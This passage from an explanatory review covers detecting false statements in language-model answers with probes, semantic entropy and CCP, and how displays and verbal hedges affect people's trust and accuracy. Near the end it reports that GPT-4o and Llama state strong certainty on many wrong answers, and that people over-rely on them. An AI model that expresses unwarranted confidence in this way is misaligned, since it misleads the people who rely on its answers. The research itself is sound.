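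Readers would notice the probes' advantage in a display. When each method wrongly marked 10% of the true details in long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the false ones and token entropy caught 30%. In an answer with 50 names and dates, 5 of them false, the probe would mark on average 3.6 false details and 4.5 true ones, so 44% of its marks would be on errors, compared with 25% for token entropy. Obeso and colleagues still consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. When they stopped the model from answering wherever the probe's score was high, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

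Errors in the labels also limit these results. In a test with planted errors, the web-search method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A probe learns some of these mistakes, and its AUROC measures how well it agrees with the imperfect labels. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the simple formula with a small neural network, which detected false tokens better than simple probes did, but a better classifier cannot correct faulty labels.

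### Costs, access and missed errors

The AUROC values in the next table come from different models and questions, so comparing values within a row is more informative than comparing them between rows.

| Method | AUROC | Token probabilities or entropy, same test | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.58–0.71 | 0.54–0.64 | 3–8% more time, plus splitting into claims | Probabilities of several alternatives |
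| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.69 | About ten more answers, plus grouping | Text only |
| Probe | 0.87–0.90 | 0.71 | Almost none after training | Internal activity of a model |

The developer of a closed model could run a probe on it while it writes. Anyone else would need a probe on an open model that reads the finished text, as with GPT-4o's code. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on five open models with text from the other models, they worked well, and the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for a model's own text. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise a larger model's errors. A probe on an open model might therefore miss many errors made by today's strongest commercial models.

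All three methods have trouble detecting errors that a model repeats consistently. These errors have low semantic entropy, as in the earlier Llama and Gemma examples, and a high CCP. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect them. A probe has a better chance because its training labels come from the web rather than from the model's consistency. But it can work only if the model's internal activity differs between misconceptions and facts, which Obeso and colleagues did not test separately.

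The probes also have difficulty with false relations between real things. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" names a real person and a real city, so it has no invented name to mark. None of the three methods can mark something the model left out, and neither could the highlights in the earlier experiments.

### Do readers gain from factuality colours?

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to display factuality scores, which in its experiments showed how well each part of an answer agreed with a source text. In the first of two experiments, 104 IBM employees saw a question about Beyoncé's films, an answer that was about half false, and a source text that they were to treat as correct. They rated the plain answer first and then six coloured versions. Each version scored either single terms or whole phrases, and either coloured every part, coloured only the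 low-scoring parts, or added numbers. Another 104 employees did the same with a medical question or one about human resources.

People preferred the version that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. It was not significantly ahead of the other coloured versions in the first experiment, but it ranked clearly first of seven in the second. The table compares this version with the plain answer on scales from 1 to 7.

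| Rating | Plain, first experiment | Coloured phrases, first | Plain, second experiment | Coloured phrases, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 2.63 | 3.31 | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| Ease of checking the answer | 4.29 | 4.74 | 4.81 | 5.03 |

Trust rose significantly in both experiments, but answers became significantly easier to check only in the first. Colouring single terms did worse in the second experiment, which had more of them, and adding a number to every term made the answer significantly harder to check than plain text.

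These ratings don't show whether people found the errors. The researchers never asked participants which statements were false, and the source text was available for checking them. The scores were also much better than any automatic method would supply. The researchers wrote them by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they computed them by comparing the altered answer with the correct original, which a real system would not have.

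Do and colleagues argue that the colours also made trust more appropriate. When people saw the colours, trust fell among those who had at first thought the answer accurate and rose among those who had doubted it. But unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate again, so part of this pattern could appear even if the colours had no effect. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had at first thought the answer accurate.

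In a later experiment with 148 people, *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared highlighting the false parts of short biographies with removing them or making them vague. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the system more when it hid the false details than when it highlighted them, though they rated the answers as equally good. Human annotators had identified the false parts, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. An automatic method would also hide some true details and leave some false ones in place, with no mark to warn readers of either.

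### Uncertainty in words

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in a sentence, which readers can understand without a legend. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and could open links or search the web. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

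People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw none. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The better accuracy seems to have come from people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, and half of the answers were right, so general wariness alone would not have raised accuracy. The hedges probably helped by making people check or think for themselves. Coloured words had no such effect in the similar experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. A sentence about doubt may be harder to overlook or misread than a red word, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and neither compared sentences with colours directly.

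Hedging does not always help. In its review of research on reliance, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes hedges that made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also cites an experiment in which the accuracy people observed affected acceptance more than the confidence the system stated.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether hedges help more when they match the model's confidence. Their 301 participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers measured the model's confidence using token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen letter. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the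 probability of "true".

The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations did not convey most of the information in the probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

The researchers then had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. Next, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

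On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and matching phrases did not make their choices more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Only participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues gave more correct answers, possibly because they could look things up, while participants in this experiment had to rely on their own knowledge.

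### The same words, different probabilities

A model can convey its confidence in words only if it and its readers attach similar probabilities to those words. Even people disagree widely about what such words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

Small changes in wording may also matter. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so only the large differences are dependable.

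Models use these words differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99, and used them to turn the words in models' answers into confidence scores. The scores predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, but worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on simple arithmetic problems. Models often used words such as "possible" with much less uncertainty than people attach to them.

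Duan and colleagues therefore learned new values from each model's record. If a model's answers with "possible" are right 90% of the time, the word gets a value close to 0.9 for that model. With these values, a single answer predicted correctness about as well as methods that draw several answers. The new values help software interpret the model, but a reader who sees "possible" will still think of something nearer 40%. A display could replace the word with one that people associate with the learned value, although people disagree about what such words mean, which would limit how well this worked.

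Models also use confident words for wrong answers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to express certainty or doubt when answering multiple-choice questions in five languages. Of the answers given with strong certainty, 15% of GPT-4o's and 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's were wrong. Leaving out such expressions doesn't solve the problem, because people rely on answers without them even more than on emphatically certain ones.

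GPT-4o also hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, while most of its English expressions were moderate or strong. This matches how people speak, since speakers hedge more in Japanese. When Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people hedged answers in both languages, participants were more likely to rely on the Japanese ones. A word-for-word Japanese translation of "I think it's" would therefore give readers a weaker warning than the English phrase does.
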